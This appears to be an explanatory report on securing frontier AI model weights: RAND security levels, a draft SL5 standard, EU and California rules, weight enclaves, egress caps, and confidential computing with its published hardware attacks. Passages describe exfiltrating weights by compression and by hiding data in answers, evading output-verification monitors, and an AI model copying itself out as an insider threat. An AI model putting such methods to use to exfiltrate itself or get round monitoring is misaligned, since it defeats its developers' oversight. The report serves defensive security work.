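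The scores are rough. RAND calls them a "center of mass" of opinion because some experts gave ranges or comments instead of numbers. The experts mostly agreed about amateurs and criminals but much less about states. Some thought the third level would stop everybody, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. RAND did not test the levels by attacking systems built to them, so the upper levels are best read as informed proposals.

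If the scores are wrong, they probably understate the threat from states. Several national security experts told RAND that the public never learns of the great majority of major state attacks. States also reuse tools and access they have already paid for, so another operation costs them far less than it would cost a newcomer.

The scores also describe a single operation, and a valuable target may face many. If a company's defences stop 95% of the operations of a certain class, and it faces 20 such operations with independent chances of success, the probability that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. RAND estimates that the most capable states can each mount more than 100 operations of the fourth class a year, though they spread these over many targets.

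### Five attackers and five levels

Each level includes all the measures in the levels below it. The table shows the attacker each level should stop, the resources RAND assumes that attacker has for a single operation, and a few of the measures the level adds.

| Level | Attacker it should stop | Resources for one operation | Some measures it adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | One person with some expertise, several days, up to $1,000 | Multi-factor login, access logs, regular software updates |
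| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | One capable professional, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Weights stored only on servers, encryption keys in a managed system, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million, or one employee with access | Work on the weights only through software that hinders copying, an insider-threat programme, two independent layers of security |
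| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hacking groups and intelligence agencies | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million, plus state resources | Limits on outgoing data built into hardware, confidential computing, four independent layers |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 specialists with skills years ahead of public knowledge, several years, up to $1 billion, plus state resources | Weights on a completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone, eight independent layers |

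SL1 and SL2 consist mostly of ordinary good practice, applied thoroughly. SL2 does not cover insiders, although RAND considers them one of the biggest risks for a company at that level. Protection against them begins at SL3, where the company must assume the attacker already has some access, either as an employee or through a software flaw that nobody else knows about. The company therefore reduces the number of people who can reach the weights and the amount of code that touches them.

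At SL4 the company stops trusting software and general-purpose hardware at the most critical points, and it has to accept lower productivity. RAND's experts disagreed sharply about how many people should have authorised access to the weights. Some insisted on no more than a few dozen, while others thought such a low limit unnecessary or unworkable.

RAND describes systems at the lower levels as ones that can "likely" stop their attackers, but it defines an SL5 system more cautiously, as one that could plausibly be claimed to do so. In 2024 RAND judged that no company could reach SL5 yet, because off-the-shelf products could not protect an internet-connected system from a determined and capable state.

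The number of layers doubles from SL3 to SL5 because states can draw on many secret software flaws. The layers help only if they are independent. If one stolen administrator password opens four of them, those four protect no better than one. Spending heavily on defense against one kind of attack doesn't make up for neglecting another, since a company with excellent encryption can still lose its weights to a bribed engineer.

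RAND advises companies to get one security level working well before they invest in the next. But a company that will need a much higher level within a few years should start early on whatever takes longest.

The budgets and headcounts in the table date from 2024, and AI is changing what a small group can do. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, which proposes a national effort to reach the top level, Nevo warns that AI models will increasingly empower attackers with few resources. RAND defines its classes by capability, such as operations about as capable as ten professionals or a hundred. Three attackers with good AI agents could therefore belong in the third class, and a company that chose its security level by counting likely attackers could choose too low a level.

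A company can also choose different protection levels for different assets. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues kept the same five attacker classes for know-how and built a parallel set of levels on top of those for weights. In their example, a company protects its weights at the fourth level and its know-how at the second because it thinks attackers are more likely to go after the weights. Strong protection is more disruptive for know-how because it restricts conversations, travel and documents, whereas weights can be kept in a few guarded places.

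### A draft standard for the highest level

RAND listed what SL5 would need but left much of it to be developed. The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit founded in March 2025, has taken up that work with engineers from AI laboratories, government security specialists and data centre operators. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), whose first draft appeared in March 2026, is written as an addition to the US government's standard catalogue of security controls, so it sets out only what SL5 requires beyond existing practice.

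The draft assumes an attacker in RAND's fifth class, with about 1,000 experts, years of work, a budget of up to $1 billion and access that a state has built up over decades. Besides the weights, it aims to protect research and software, the data that goes into a model, which an attacker could poison, and the outputs, which an attacker could use for distillation. It covers sabotage as well as copying. Thiergart and colleagues treat an AI model that tries to copy itself out of the company as a kind of insider, though they leave measures specific to that threat for a later version.

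The draft's main case is a laboratory close to automating its own AI research, which OpenAI has said it expects by 2028. According to the draft, such a laboratory would earn more from using its best model internally than from selling access to it. This assumption makes the engineering easier. RAND had to allow for a model that customers reach over the internet at all hours, while the draft describes a network with no outside connection, used for training, research and internal work, with the weights in still more isolated enclaves inside it. The draft does not give a complete design for SL5 protection of a model that is also sold through an API.

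The Task Force wants laboratories to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to put it into effect within six months of deciding to. Laboratories can change procedures and move equipment in six months, but that is far too little time to construct a building shielded against escaping signals, or to design a chip that protects weights even when the computer around it has been compromised. Chip features take years to develop, and customers have to request them before the manufacturer finalizes the design. The first draft therefore concentrates on requirements with long lead times.

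In effect, the Task Force is asking laboratories to pay for special buildings and chips years before they know whether they will need them. Some of the money may be wasted, but a laboratory that waits until the threat is obvious can't make up the lost time by spending more.

Some of the obstacles are outside a laboratory's control. Thiergart and colleagues don't know whether a private company can vet its staff well enough without the government's help, or whether anyone can reliably detect poisoned training data. They are also unsure whether encrypted links between distant sites can withstand attacks by a state. If the links can't, a laboratory may have to move large amounts of data between sites on physical media, which could rule out training one model across several data centres.

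### Laws that require physical control

Copyright and trade secret law let a company protect its weights badly and bear the loss. Lawmakers in the EU and California have begun to treat weak protection as a danger to the public as well, and now require developers of the most advanced models to secure them or at least explain how they do it.

Article 55 of the EU AI Act applies to general-purpose AI models with systemic risk, a category that covers only the most advanced models. Their providers must ensure adequate cybersecurity for both the model and its physical infrastructure. "Adequate" is vague, so most providers rely on a code of practice that independent experts drew up. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, signing is voluntary, and signatories can show that they comply with the Act by following the code. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft,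 Mistral and OpenAI have signed all of it, and xAI has signed the chapter on safety and security. Providers that don't sign must still meet Article 55 and prove it in some other way.

Under the *Code of Practice* (2025), a provider begins by writing down a "Security Goal" that names the attackers it intends to stop. The list must include outsiders who don't work for a state, insiders, and any other attackers the provider expects, given what its models can do now and will soon be able to do. The provider then has to put measures in place that meet the goal. For weights that it hasn't published, these include:

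- a register of every device and location that holds a copy, with alerts when someone copies the weights to a device the company doesn't manage
- strong encryption in storage and in transit, with the keys on a dedicated security chip
- confidential computing "as appropriate"
- limits on how fast data can leave through any interface to the weights
- background checks on people who could gain access to the weights
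- data centres open only to staff who need to be there, with regular searches for intruders and unauthorised devices

A provider may replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same purpose, but it must justify the change in a report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The report must also explain how far the provider's security matches international standards or other guidance, and the code gives RAND's report as an example. If someone steals the weights, the provider must normally send an initial report within five days of learning of the theft.

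The code doesn't prescribe a RAND level. But its minimum list of attackers includes criminals and insiders, who make up RAND's third class, so a provider that protects against everyone on the list ends up near SL3. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, also sets SL3 as the minimum in its *Safety Security Framework*, an example framework for developers, with higher requirements for riskier models. It is harder to judge whether a provider "expects" states to attack it. A leading laboratory could hardly deny expecting such attacks, but the code leaves that judgement to the laboratory.

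The code also exempts any model that is less capable than at least one model whose weights are free to download. This is sensible, since a thief has little use for a model when a better one is free. But open-weight models are only months behind the best models, so a model that leads the field at its release could become exempt within a year. The company may still want to guard it, because weights can reveal some of the methods used to make them.

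Until August 2026, breaching these duties carried no penalties. Since 2 August, the Commission has been able to inspect models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). For models that were already on the market when the rules began to apply, enforcement starts in 2027 (SCL, *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available*). The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). But its evaluation unit has only 36 staff (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*), so for now the Office will probably depend heavily on what providers tell it.

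Andrš (2026) argues in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that the Act may apply even to models that a company never releases. This matters for the kind of laboratory the SL5 Task Force has in mind, whose most valuable model is used in-house.

California requires less than the EU. SB 53, enacted in September 2025 and in effect since January 2026, requires large developers of frontier models to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) says the framework must describe, among other things, the cybersecurity practices that protect unreleased weights from unauthorised changes or transfer. The duty applies to companies with annual revenue above $500 million, according to Data Privacy and Security Insider's *AI at the Frontier* (2025). The law sets no minimum standard for those practices and, unlike the EU's rules, imposes no duty to protect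 physical infrastructure.

An earlier bill, SB 1047, would have gone further by requiring developers to put cybersecurity protections in place before they began training a model. The governor vetoed it, and the legislature left that requirement out of SB 53, as Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains. SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident is also narrow. In the version in the *SB53 APCP Analysis* (2025), a legislative committee's account of the bill, the theft of weights counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. Stealing a model and secretly running it abroad would not meet that part of the definition, but it would start the five-day clock in the EU.

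SB 53 may still have some effect through publicity, because customers and investors can compare what the companies have published. A developer that describes strong security and then neglects it would also find it harder to persuade a court in a trade secret case that it had taken reasonable measures.

### Choosing a level for two companies

A hypothetical company with 150 employees and $80 million in annual revenue sells access to a closed model for processing insurance claims. Free open-weight models are better at almost everything else, so neither an intelligence service nor a criminal who wants help with hacking has a reason to steal the company's model. The likely thieves are an opportunistic hacker seeking a ransom and an employee leaving for a competitor.

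SL2 deals with the hacker but not the employee, so the company has to decide whether to pay for SL3. Suppose a theft would cost it $30 million in lost sales, and full SL3 would reduce the chance of a theft from 4% a year to 1%. The upgrade would prevent an average loss of $900,000 a year (3% of $30 million), so it isn't worth buying if it costs $3 million a year. The probabilities are guesses, as they would be for a real company, but SL3 would still look too expensive even if the benefit were three times as large.

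The better choice is SL2 throughout, plus the few SL3 measures that most directly address employees. The company can restrict the weights to a handful of engineers, have everyone else use the model through an interface, and require two people to approve any copy. The company is too small for SB 53's framework requirement to apply. Article 55 probably doesn't apply either, and if it did, the code would exempt a model that is less capable than a freely available one.

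A leading laboratory can't use the same calculation, because other people would bear much of the harm from a theft. If its best model can find flaws in widely used software, a thief could use it to attack hospitals or power companies that have never dealt with the laboratory. A laboratory that counts only its own losses will therefore spend too little on security. RAND similarly accepts that companies may set their own standards where only their money is at stake, but not where their security affects society at large.

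This laboratory needs at least SL3 for every model that is still ahead of the open-weight ones. Its strongest model needs SL4, since states have good reason to want it and can try repeatedly to steal it. SL5 is not yet achievable, but if the laboratory expects to automate much of its research by the end of the decade, it should already be choosing sites and negotiating with chip makers. Its know-how may need a different level from its weights. If its lead depends mainly on training methods, it will want at least SL3 for those too, because SL2 offers little protection against its own staff.

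Once an open-weight rival clearly overtakes one of the laboratory's older models, a thief gains much less by stealing the older model. The laboratory can then move that model to cheaper protection, provided its weights don't reveal methods the laboratory still uses.

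## Isolating the weights and limiting what can leave

Once a company knows which attackers it wants to stop, it finds every copy of the weights, reduces the number of people and systems that can access them, puts the remaining copies in a small isolated network called a weight enclave, and limits how fast data can leave that network. This egress limit works because a leading model's weights are so large that they take a long time to send over a slow connection.

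### Finding the copies and cutting access

A model's weights usually exist in many copies. Training saves a copy at regular intervals in case of a crash, engineers make more for experiments, and every data centre that serves the model needs its own. Some of these data centres belong to other companies. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic lists Claude Opus 4.6, then its best model, as available through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds as well as directly. An inventory of copies also has to include versions that engineers have compressed to make them cheaper to run, since these are easier to steal because of their smaller size and work almost as well.

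The company can then delete the copies nobody needs and make new ones harder to create. Anthropic's cloud systems block attempts to write weights to storage outside its security perimeter. Only devices that Anthropic manages can log in to systems containing weights, and users of privileged accounts have to log in again every hour. Sensitive systems also reject requests from unapproved network locations even when the credentials are valid, so a stolen login should not work from the thief's own computer.

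Most employees don't need access to the weights. The draft SL5 standard by Thiergart and colleagues lists four main kinds of work that require it: training a model, fine-tuning it (training it further for a particular purpose), running it, and studying its internal workings. Everyone else can send the model questions through an interface, as customers do.

### Inside the enclave

In the SL5 draft, most research happens on an outer network with no outside connection. The weight enclaves within it contain only the machines that need the weights and the minimum software needed to run them.

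An enclave blocks all software by default and runs only programs on an approved list. Engineers have to test each program and sign it cryptographically before it goes in. The draft also bans interactive coding, so a researcher can't open a session on an enclave machine and type commands. Someone who could do that could also write a program that copies the weights. The ban is a serious restriction, because AI researchers often work by trying something, looking at the result and changing a line.

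The outer network is more permissive, so researchers can run code there without full human review, provided it stays on confined machines with few privileges. The same applies to code that AI models write. In the automated laboratory the draft describes, a model inside the enclave designs experiments that run outside it, so the code the model writes never runs alongside the model's weights.

Approved code can enter the enclave and answers can leave it, but hardware at the boundary limits the rate of all outgoing data. This hardware cap should hold even if an attacker controls everything inside the enclave undetected, whereas a software cap would fail if the attacker took over the machine enforcing it. The discussion under Greenblatt's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* (2024), an early and detailed case for such caps, suggests using a very basic device without even an operating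 system. Such a device has fewer flaws than a modern server, and engineers can check it more thoroughly.

Thiergart and colleagues leave each laboratory to set the cap according to the size of its models and the attackers it expects. They suggest that a laboratory with a low cap could move systems that need a lot of data into the enclave, summarise results before sending them out, and remove the long working notes that a reasoning model writes before its answer. The model could also send out only the plan of an experiment and let a weaker model outside fill in the details.

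### The limits Anthropic has deployed

Anthropic introduced egress limits, which restrict the flow of data out of the environments that hold weights, when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Security systems can also block traffic that looks unusual. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the limits as preliminary and more experimental than most of the 100 or more other controls added at the time. Anthropic expected to lower the limits over time until even a thief who had broken through most of its other defences would find it very difficult to finish stealing the weights before someone noticed.

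Limiting outbound data also had a more immediate benefit. Anthropic first had to find out what was leaving its systems and why, which it says improved its ability to detect and respond to attacks. Many companies would probably learn something from the same exercise, even if they never got the limit very low.

By February 2026, Anthropic was claiming only that the limits made the theft of multi-terabyte weights slower and easier to detect. It hasn't published the rates, which would help an attacker, so outsiders can't work out how long a theft would take. Its protections also don't cover states that target Anthropic specifically or insiders who can get access to systems that process the weights. This is somewhat less protection than RAND's SL3, which covers an employee with access.

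### How long a theft takes

The basic calculation is a single division:

time to steal = compressed size of the model in bits ÷ usable outbound rate in bits per second

A model with one trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up 8 trillion bits. Copying it out would take about 22 hours at 100 megabits a second, about the speed of a home broadband connection, and about 93 days at 1 megabit a second.

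A thief may have to stay well below the cap, because filling the whole connection would stop customers from getting answers, and they would complain. A thief who can safely use only a tenth of a 100-megabit connection needs more than nine days to send the file. But the cap has to cover all exits combined, because a thief who controls a thousand servers can send a thousandth of the file from each.

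The extra time helps the company catch a theft only if it is monitoring for one. If it has a 1% chance each day of noticing a theft in progress, it would catch the 93-day theft about 61% of the time and the 22-hour theft less than 1% of the time. The stolen model also loses value while the thief waits. Open-weight models are about four months behind, so a thief who started on release day and needed 93 days would have roughly a month before a similar model was free to download.

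### Customers set a floor under the limit

A provider can't set the cap on outgoing data below the rate it needs to send answers to its users. In *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) assume that a typical chat user receives ten pages of text a day, or 240,000 bits. At that rate, a connection of 1 megabit a second would serve about 360,000 users. A service with 10 million users needs 28 megabits a second on average and more at busy times. A thief who could use all 28 would be able to copy out the trillion-weight model in a little over three days.

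Ten pages is also a low figure for anyone who uses AI agents, and other media require much more traffic. One image a day multiplies each user's traffic by about 50. The same 10 million users would then need 1.4 gigabits a second, enough to copy out the model in under two hours. As a partial remedy, Brown and colleagues suggest putting the language model behind its own narrow connection and producing images and speech on separate machines, so that only text has to cross the boundary around the most valuable weights.

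Greenblatt was fairly optimistic that a developer's best model would produce little enough text for a cap to work. A developer that expected to generate far more text than it had trained on would do better to spend more on training, so the two amounts should be within a factor of about 100 of each other. Under the usual training rules of the time, a model had about one weight for every 20 tokens of training text. The total text a model sends out over its commercial life might therefore be roughly the same size as its weights. Most of the tokens a model processes are input, which doesn't have to leave the data centre.

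This is a loose argument, and Greenblatt treated it as one, giving a 25% chance that a cap could cheaply guarantee that nobody stole the weights without getting past the data centre's physical security. Greenblatt gave a 60% chance that restricting uploads would at least be a useful line of defence. A later note was less hopeful, because developers had begun to favour smaller models that do more reasoning per answer. This weakens the argument only somewhat, since the reasoning doesn't usually have to be sent to users. But the argument works best for a large model with few users, and a company's most popular model is often a smaller one.

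### How far a thief can shrink the weights

The formula uses the compressed size because a thief can compress the file before sending it. Developers already compress models two- to fourfold to run them cheaply, but those models still have to run quickly while compressed. Brown and colleagues studied a thief who doesn't need that speed and can use some computing power to repair the model after the theft.

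The paper's main experiment compressed Qwen2-1.5B, a small open-weight model, from 16 bits per weight to 1.15, about a 14-fold reduction, which the paper rounds up to 16. After the repair, the model scored 54.9% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, compared with 56.5% for the original. Compression like this would eliminate most of the time needed to steal the weights, with almost no loss in quality.

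The evidence for larger models is weaker. The score of a version with 7 billion weights fell from 70.5% to 48.5% when the researchers compressed it to about 1.5 bits per weight, although they also gave it far less repair training. The paper suggests that ratios of 100 or more might be possible, but this is based on how closely the compressed weights of a 70-billion-weight model matched the originals numerically. The researchers didn't test whether that model still worked.

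They estimated how much compression would speed up the theft of a model like GPT-4, with 1.8 trillion weights at 16 bits each. In their scenario, the thief controls 200,000 customer accounts and hides data in a tenth of everything those accounts receive. By their figures, the theft takes about 118 days without compression and less than four days with 32-fold compression if the service sends text and images. On a text-only service, it takes about 6,000 days without compression and 188 with it.

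A defender should treat these estimates as bad cases rather than forecasts. Compressing 32-fold leaves half a bit per weight, and even the small model's MMLU score had dropped to 48.4% at slightly more bits than that. The calculation also assumes the company has a 0.1% chance of detecting the theft each day, however much data the thief sends. It leaves out the computation the thief would have to run on the company's servers, which might reveal the theft.

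Compression also saves a thief less time when the company has already compressed the weights somewhat. The trillion-weight model in the example above uses 8 bits per weight, so compressing it to 1.15 bits is a sevenfold reduction, which would cut the theft at 1 megabit a second from 93 days to 13. Still, if a company sets its cap according to the size of the file on its disks, a thief who compresses the weights would finish much sooner than the company expects.

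Brown and colleagues also tried to make theft harder by changing the weights. Extra training to make the weights resist compression increased their compressed size by only 3–10%. Another idea was to keep rearranging the weights without changing what the model does, so that fragments stolen on different days wouldn't fit together. They found a way to undo this for a single layer, though recovering a whole model proved much harder. They had more success with a hidden mark that records where and when a copy was made, which helps trace a stolen model but doesn't slow the theft. The mark takes a tenth of a second to add and survived further training, but they didn't test it against someone trying to remove it.

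### How far the company can shrink its answers

The company can use compression too. If its answers take up less space, it can serve the same customers under a lower cap.

Language models are good at compressing text. Suppose the sender and the receiver both run the same small model, which predicts each token from the ones before it. The sender has to transmit only enough information to correct the predictions, and the receiver can rebuild the exact text. Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026) tested this on real chatbot conversations in *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*. An ordinary open-weight model reduced the text to 18% of its original size, and versions trained on particular topics reduced it to 9%. Gzip, a standard compression program, reduced it to only 77% by the same measure.

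The small model has to run outside the enclave, on machines that send customers the full text. Greenblatt, who had proposed much the same arrangement, recommended using a model whose theft wouldn't matter much. An open-weight model is ideal, since anyone can already download it.

For the service with 10 million text users, tenfold compression would reduce the rate it needs from 28 megabits a second to about 3, and stealing the trillion-weight model would take 33 days instead of three. If the thief then compressed the weights sevenfold, the theft would take about five days. Compressing the answers roughly cancels the thief's gain from compressing the weights, but the thief keeps that gain if the company leaves its text uncompressed.

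Larger savings require changing the answer. On competition mathematics problems, Rinberg and colleagues had the model rewrite its solution as briefly as possible, then compressed the result to 3–4% of the original size. They also tried an extreme method based on the game Twenty Questions. A weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, attempts a problem outside the enclave and writes ten yes-or-no questions about its attempt. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, answers them inside the enclave, and Haiku revises its work. The enclave can run its own copy of Haiku to reproduce the questions, so only the ten answers have to leave, at one bit each.

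This method fixed 23–72% of the problems that Haiku had failed and a stronger model could solve on the easier benchmarks, and 7–38% on the harder ones. These figures overstate the method's benefit. When Haiku answered its own questions instead, it often did nearly as well. It fixed 19% of school mathematics problems alone and 23% with Opus's help, and it did better alone on competition problems. The 72% comes from a set of only 12 problems. Opus could also see the correct answer when it replied, which it couldn't in real use.

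The study didn't test open-ended work such as writing or advice, where a yes or no conveys less. Even with the exact method, tiny numerical differences between machines can make the text impossible to decode, because both copies of the small model must make identical predictions. Ordinary compression with a shared model still looks closer to commercial use than ten-bit answers do.

### Checking answers for hidden data

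Providers can also slow a thief by reducing the share of outbound traffic that can carry stolen data. An attacker who controls the server running the model can hide pieces of the weights in ordinary answers by steering the choice of words, a form of steganography (hiding a message inside an innocent one). Filters that look for strange text can miss this because the answers still read naturally.

*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen et al., 2025) proposes running the model again to check its answers. A model chooses each token partly at random, but the randomness comes from a starting number called a seed, so a second computer with the same model, prompt and seed should make nearly all the same choices. In the paper's experiments, rounding differences between runs made only about 2% of tokens uncertain. This leaves a correctly working server very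 little freedom in what it sends, so an attacker using the server to leak data must hide the data within that freedom or produce tokens the model probably wouldn't have chosen.

The system works in three steps:

1. A log records every prompt, answer and seed.
2. A separate verification server reruns a random sample of them.
3. The server flags tokens that the model was unlikely to have produced, and the security team investigates.

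Checking costs less than generating, because the server can process a finished answer in one pass instead of writing it token by token.

The researchers tested the method on four open-weight models with 3 to 30 billion weights, using 500 prompts from real conversations. On the largest, an attacker who wanted to avoid detection could use less than 0.5% of the answers' capacity for hidden data, with a false-alarm rate below 1%. In their example, a service sends out about a terabyte a day, so an attacker could extract a one-terabyte model in about a day without checks. The checks would increase that to more than 200 days.

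That result depends on several assumptions. The verification server and the log must not be compromised, even though the attacker already controls the server next to them. The attacker must not be able to predict which answers the company will check. The data must have no other way out, such as signals hidden in the timing of replies or a drive carried out of the building. Rinberg and colleagues also leave open whether an attacker could write prompts that create more doubtful tokens than ordinary ones do. Their tests didn't cover speculative decoding, a common way to speed up a model by having a smaller one draft the text. They say the method only detects hidden data and can't protect weights by itself.

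Checking that a model's answers come from a particular set of weights seems to be practical. In an October 2026 update to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, Anthropic reports a prototype that does this on its production traffic. While building it, Anthropic began to cryptographically sign all its internal token traffic, which has already caught one rare and harmless fault. Reliability alone could justify part of the cost, since a check that detects tampering also detects bugs.

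### What isolation costs

The SL5 draft's restrictions may hinder training the most. Developers increasingly want to train one model across several data centres, because a single site may not have enough power or chips. Under the draft, each enclave has to stay within one building, and enclaves can't connect directly over a network. Developers have to move anything too large for the cap between enclaves on encrypted drives.

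In ordinary training, the machines constantly exchange updates to the weights, and an uncompressed update is about as large as the weights themselves. A cap low enough to prevent theft also prevents this training. At 1 megabit a second, a single update for the trillion-weight model would take about three months. Thiergart and colleagues mention exchanging updates on drives once a day, at least for some kinds of training, but call the idea speculative. Unless someone finds a better method, a laboratory will have to choose between the strictest isolation and the largest training runs.

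The drives are also a risk, because one that carries a finished model from the training site to another enclave holds everything the cap was protecting and is allowed to leave the building. The model's security then depends on the encryption and on whoever has the key.

Isolation also slows people down, and Anthropic's experience suggests that the extent is hard to judge in advance. In May 2026, it said early discussions had left it sceptical that isolated networks were feasible within one or two years. By October, it had built prototype environments to measure the loss of productivity, and it planned to move some of the systems that run its models into isolated environments soon. It gave no figure for the loss, and it had postponed the physical security that a full version would need. Running a finished model is probably the easiest part to isolate, because the software changes less often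 than research code.

A cap on outbound data can also interfere with selling new products. A team that wants to add video to a text service may need hundreds of times as much outbound data. Someone must have the authority to refuse such requests, because if the company raises the cap for every launch, it will soon be too high to stop anyone from copying out the weights.

### Small models and short secrets

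Egress limits protect large files but do very little to protect small ones. The table shows how long a thief would need to copy out different items at the full permitted rate.

| What the thief sends | Size in bits | At 100 megabits a second | At 1 megabit a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| One trillion weights at one byte each | 8 trillion | 22 hours | 93 days |
| The same model at 1.15 bits per weight | 1.15 trillion | 3 hours | 13 days |
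| 8 billion weights at one byte each | 64 billion | 11 minutes | 18 hours |
| Ten pages of text | 240,000 | Less than a second | Less than a second |

A bandwidth cap does little for a company that sells a small specialised model, like the insurance-claims firm described earlier. Someone could copy its model out overnight even at 1 megabit a second, and its customers probably need more bandwidth than that. The company should spend the money instead on controlling who can read the file. The SL5 draft explicitly assumes that a model is much larger than the outputs that have to cross the boundary, and calls for other controls where it isn't.

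A cap on outgoing data does not protect know-how that fits in a few pages, or encryption keys, which are typically 256 bits long. If a company keeps encrypted backups of its weights outside the enclave, a thief can copy them from that less protected storage and then needs only the key, which passes through the strictest cap in a fraction of a millisecond. The inventory therefore has to include encrypted copies, and the keys need at least as much protection as the weights.

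## Protecting weights in use, in the chip and in the building

A company can encrypt every stored copy of its weights and guard the keys well, but a chip needs the unencrypted weights to run the model. Methods for computing on encrypted data exist, though they are far too slow for a large model. The server therefore decrypts the weights when it loads the model and keeps them in memory while the model runs. During that time, anyone who controls the machine can try to read them.

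Confidential computing is the usual way to protect weights in use. The hardware sets aside a protected area, called a trusted execution environment, and keeps the data in it encrypted or isolated even from the machine's operator. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, describes this as a layer on top of encryption in storage and in transit.

### From the chip's identity to the decrypted weights

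Products differ in the details, but they generally follow the same order:

1. The manufacturer builds a secret key into each chip, which gives the chip an identity that outsiders can check.
2. When the machine starts, the hardware computes a short fingerprint of the software it loads. Changing the software changes the fingerprint.
3. The chip signs a report containing the fingerprint. This signed report is the attestation.
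4. A key server, run by the owner of the weights or someone the owner trusts, checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with a list of approved software.
5. If they match, the key server sends the decryption key in a form that only the attested software can open, and that software decrypts the weights inside the protected area.

A large model runs mostly on accelerators, chips such as Nvidia's GPUs that do the heavy arithmetic, so the protected area has to include them as well as the main processor. According to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026), the main processor and the GPU each produce an attestation, and the GPU releases its session keys only after the whole chain has been verified. All data sent between the processor and the GPUs, or from one GPU to another, is encrypted.

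*CloakLM* (2026) points out that the weights sit unencrypted in GPU memory and that the hardware controls which programs may read them. Encrypting that memory would slow the model down too much, because the chip rereads the weights on every pass through the model.

### What the host can no longer see

An administrator at a cloud company can normally copy the memory of a customer's virtual machine, because the administrator controls the hypervisor, the software that runs all the virtual machines on a server. Confidential computing encrypts that memory, so an administrator or a hacker who has taken over the host gets only scrambled data. This is a large gain, since many more people can attack a server over a network than can walk up to it.

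But the cloud company also owns the building, and confidential computing doesn't remove the need to trust it there. *C8s* (2026), a design for running protected software across many servers, treats the company as untrusted in operating the hypervisor but explicitly assumes it won't tamper with the chips and memory. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, explains that designers have favoured protection that slows computation very little, even if that meant giving up resistance to physical attack.

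Attestation identifies the software but doesn't show that it is safe. An approved program with a bug that writes weights to an unprotected disk will still pass every check, so the owner should keep the approved list short, as in a weight enclave. The protection itself can also have flaws. *Mior* (2026) and *SKYFALL* describe attacks on AMD's version that need control of the host but no physical access.

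A key can also go to the wrong machine. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports that researchers led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden found that an attacker could divert a connection meant for a genuine protected server to a compromised one. The attestation protocol checks what software a server runs but doesn't check where the server is. The researchers tested seven ways of tying the attestation to the connection, and none prevented the diversion.

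### What commercial accelerators lack

The draft SL5 standard requires stronger protection than manufacturers currently sell. Thiergart and colleagues note that the threat models for commercial accelerators exclude physical attacks, and that Nvidia's Blackwell GPU depends on the main processor's protected area to isolate its memory and verify its code. If an attacker breaks the main processor's protection, the GPU's may fail too.

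Under the draft's proposal, data would reach the accelerator encrypted, and the accelerator would block the host's access to the relevant memory before decrypting anything. It would encrypt the results before the host could access them. The host couldn't override these protections, even with full administrator rights. The proposal also includes tamper protection around the compute cores and memory, where the weights are unencrypted, possibly with a mechanism that erases the weights when it detects an intrusion.

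Signed code leaves another gap, because a compromised host might run a series of authorised operations that together copy out the weights. The draft describes two remedies as promising. One is for the chip's firmware to accept operations only in an approved order. Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design that also removes the need to trust the main processor, has demonstrated this. The other is to merge many small operations into a few large ones and verify that these can't leak data, alone or in combination. A laboratory could do that without waiting for a chip maker, but its engineers would have to maintain more complicated software. Thiergart and colleagues don't know whether either approach is feasible for all the work a laboratory does, or whether suitable chips will arrive in time.

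### Breaking the protection with a cheap circuit board

The exclusion of physical attacks may be hard to justify, because researchers have shown since 2025 that such attacks don't need an expensive laboratory. In each of the attacks below, the attacker fits a small device called an interposer between the processor and a memory module. The attacker also needs control of the host's software.

| Attack | Published | Memory type | Cost of equipment | Main result |
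|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | 2025 | DDR4, an older type | About $50 | Read and changed protected memory |
| TEE.fail | October 2025 | DDR5, used in current servers | Under $1,000 | Extracted keys, including one used to sign attestations |
| DDRop | September 2026 | DDR5 | $159 | Read protected memory and forged an attestation on Intel machines |

Earlier work had put the cost of equipment for this kind of attack at about $170,000. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) carried out such an attack with second-hand equipment that a hobbyist could buy. They took a signing key from a fully updated Intel machine, which let them produce valid attestations for software running without protection. They also passed Nvidia's check while running AI workloads without protection, by presenting an Nvidia attestation from a different computer as their own.

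Stealing a signing key is more dangerous than reading one server's memory. If a company's key server accepts any genuine Intel processor, a thief can buy a server, extract its signing key at home and pose as an approved machine. The thief still needs a copy of the encrypted weights and a way to reach the key server, but doesn't have to enter the company's data centre.

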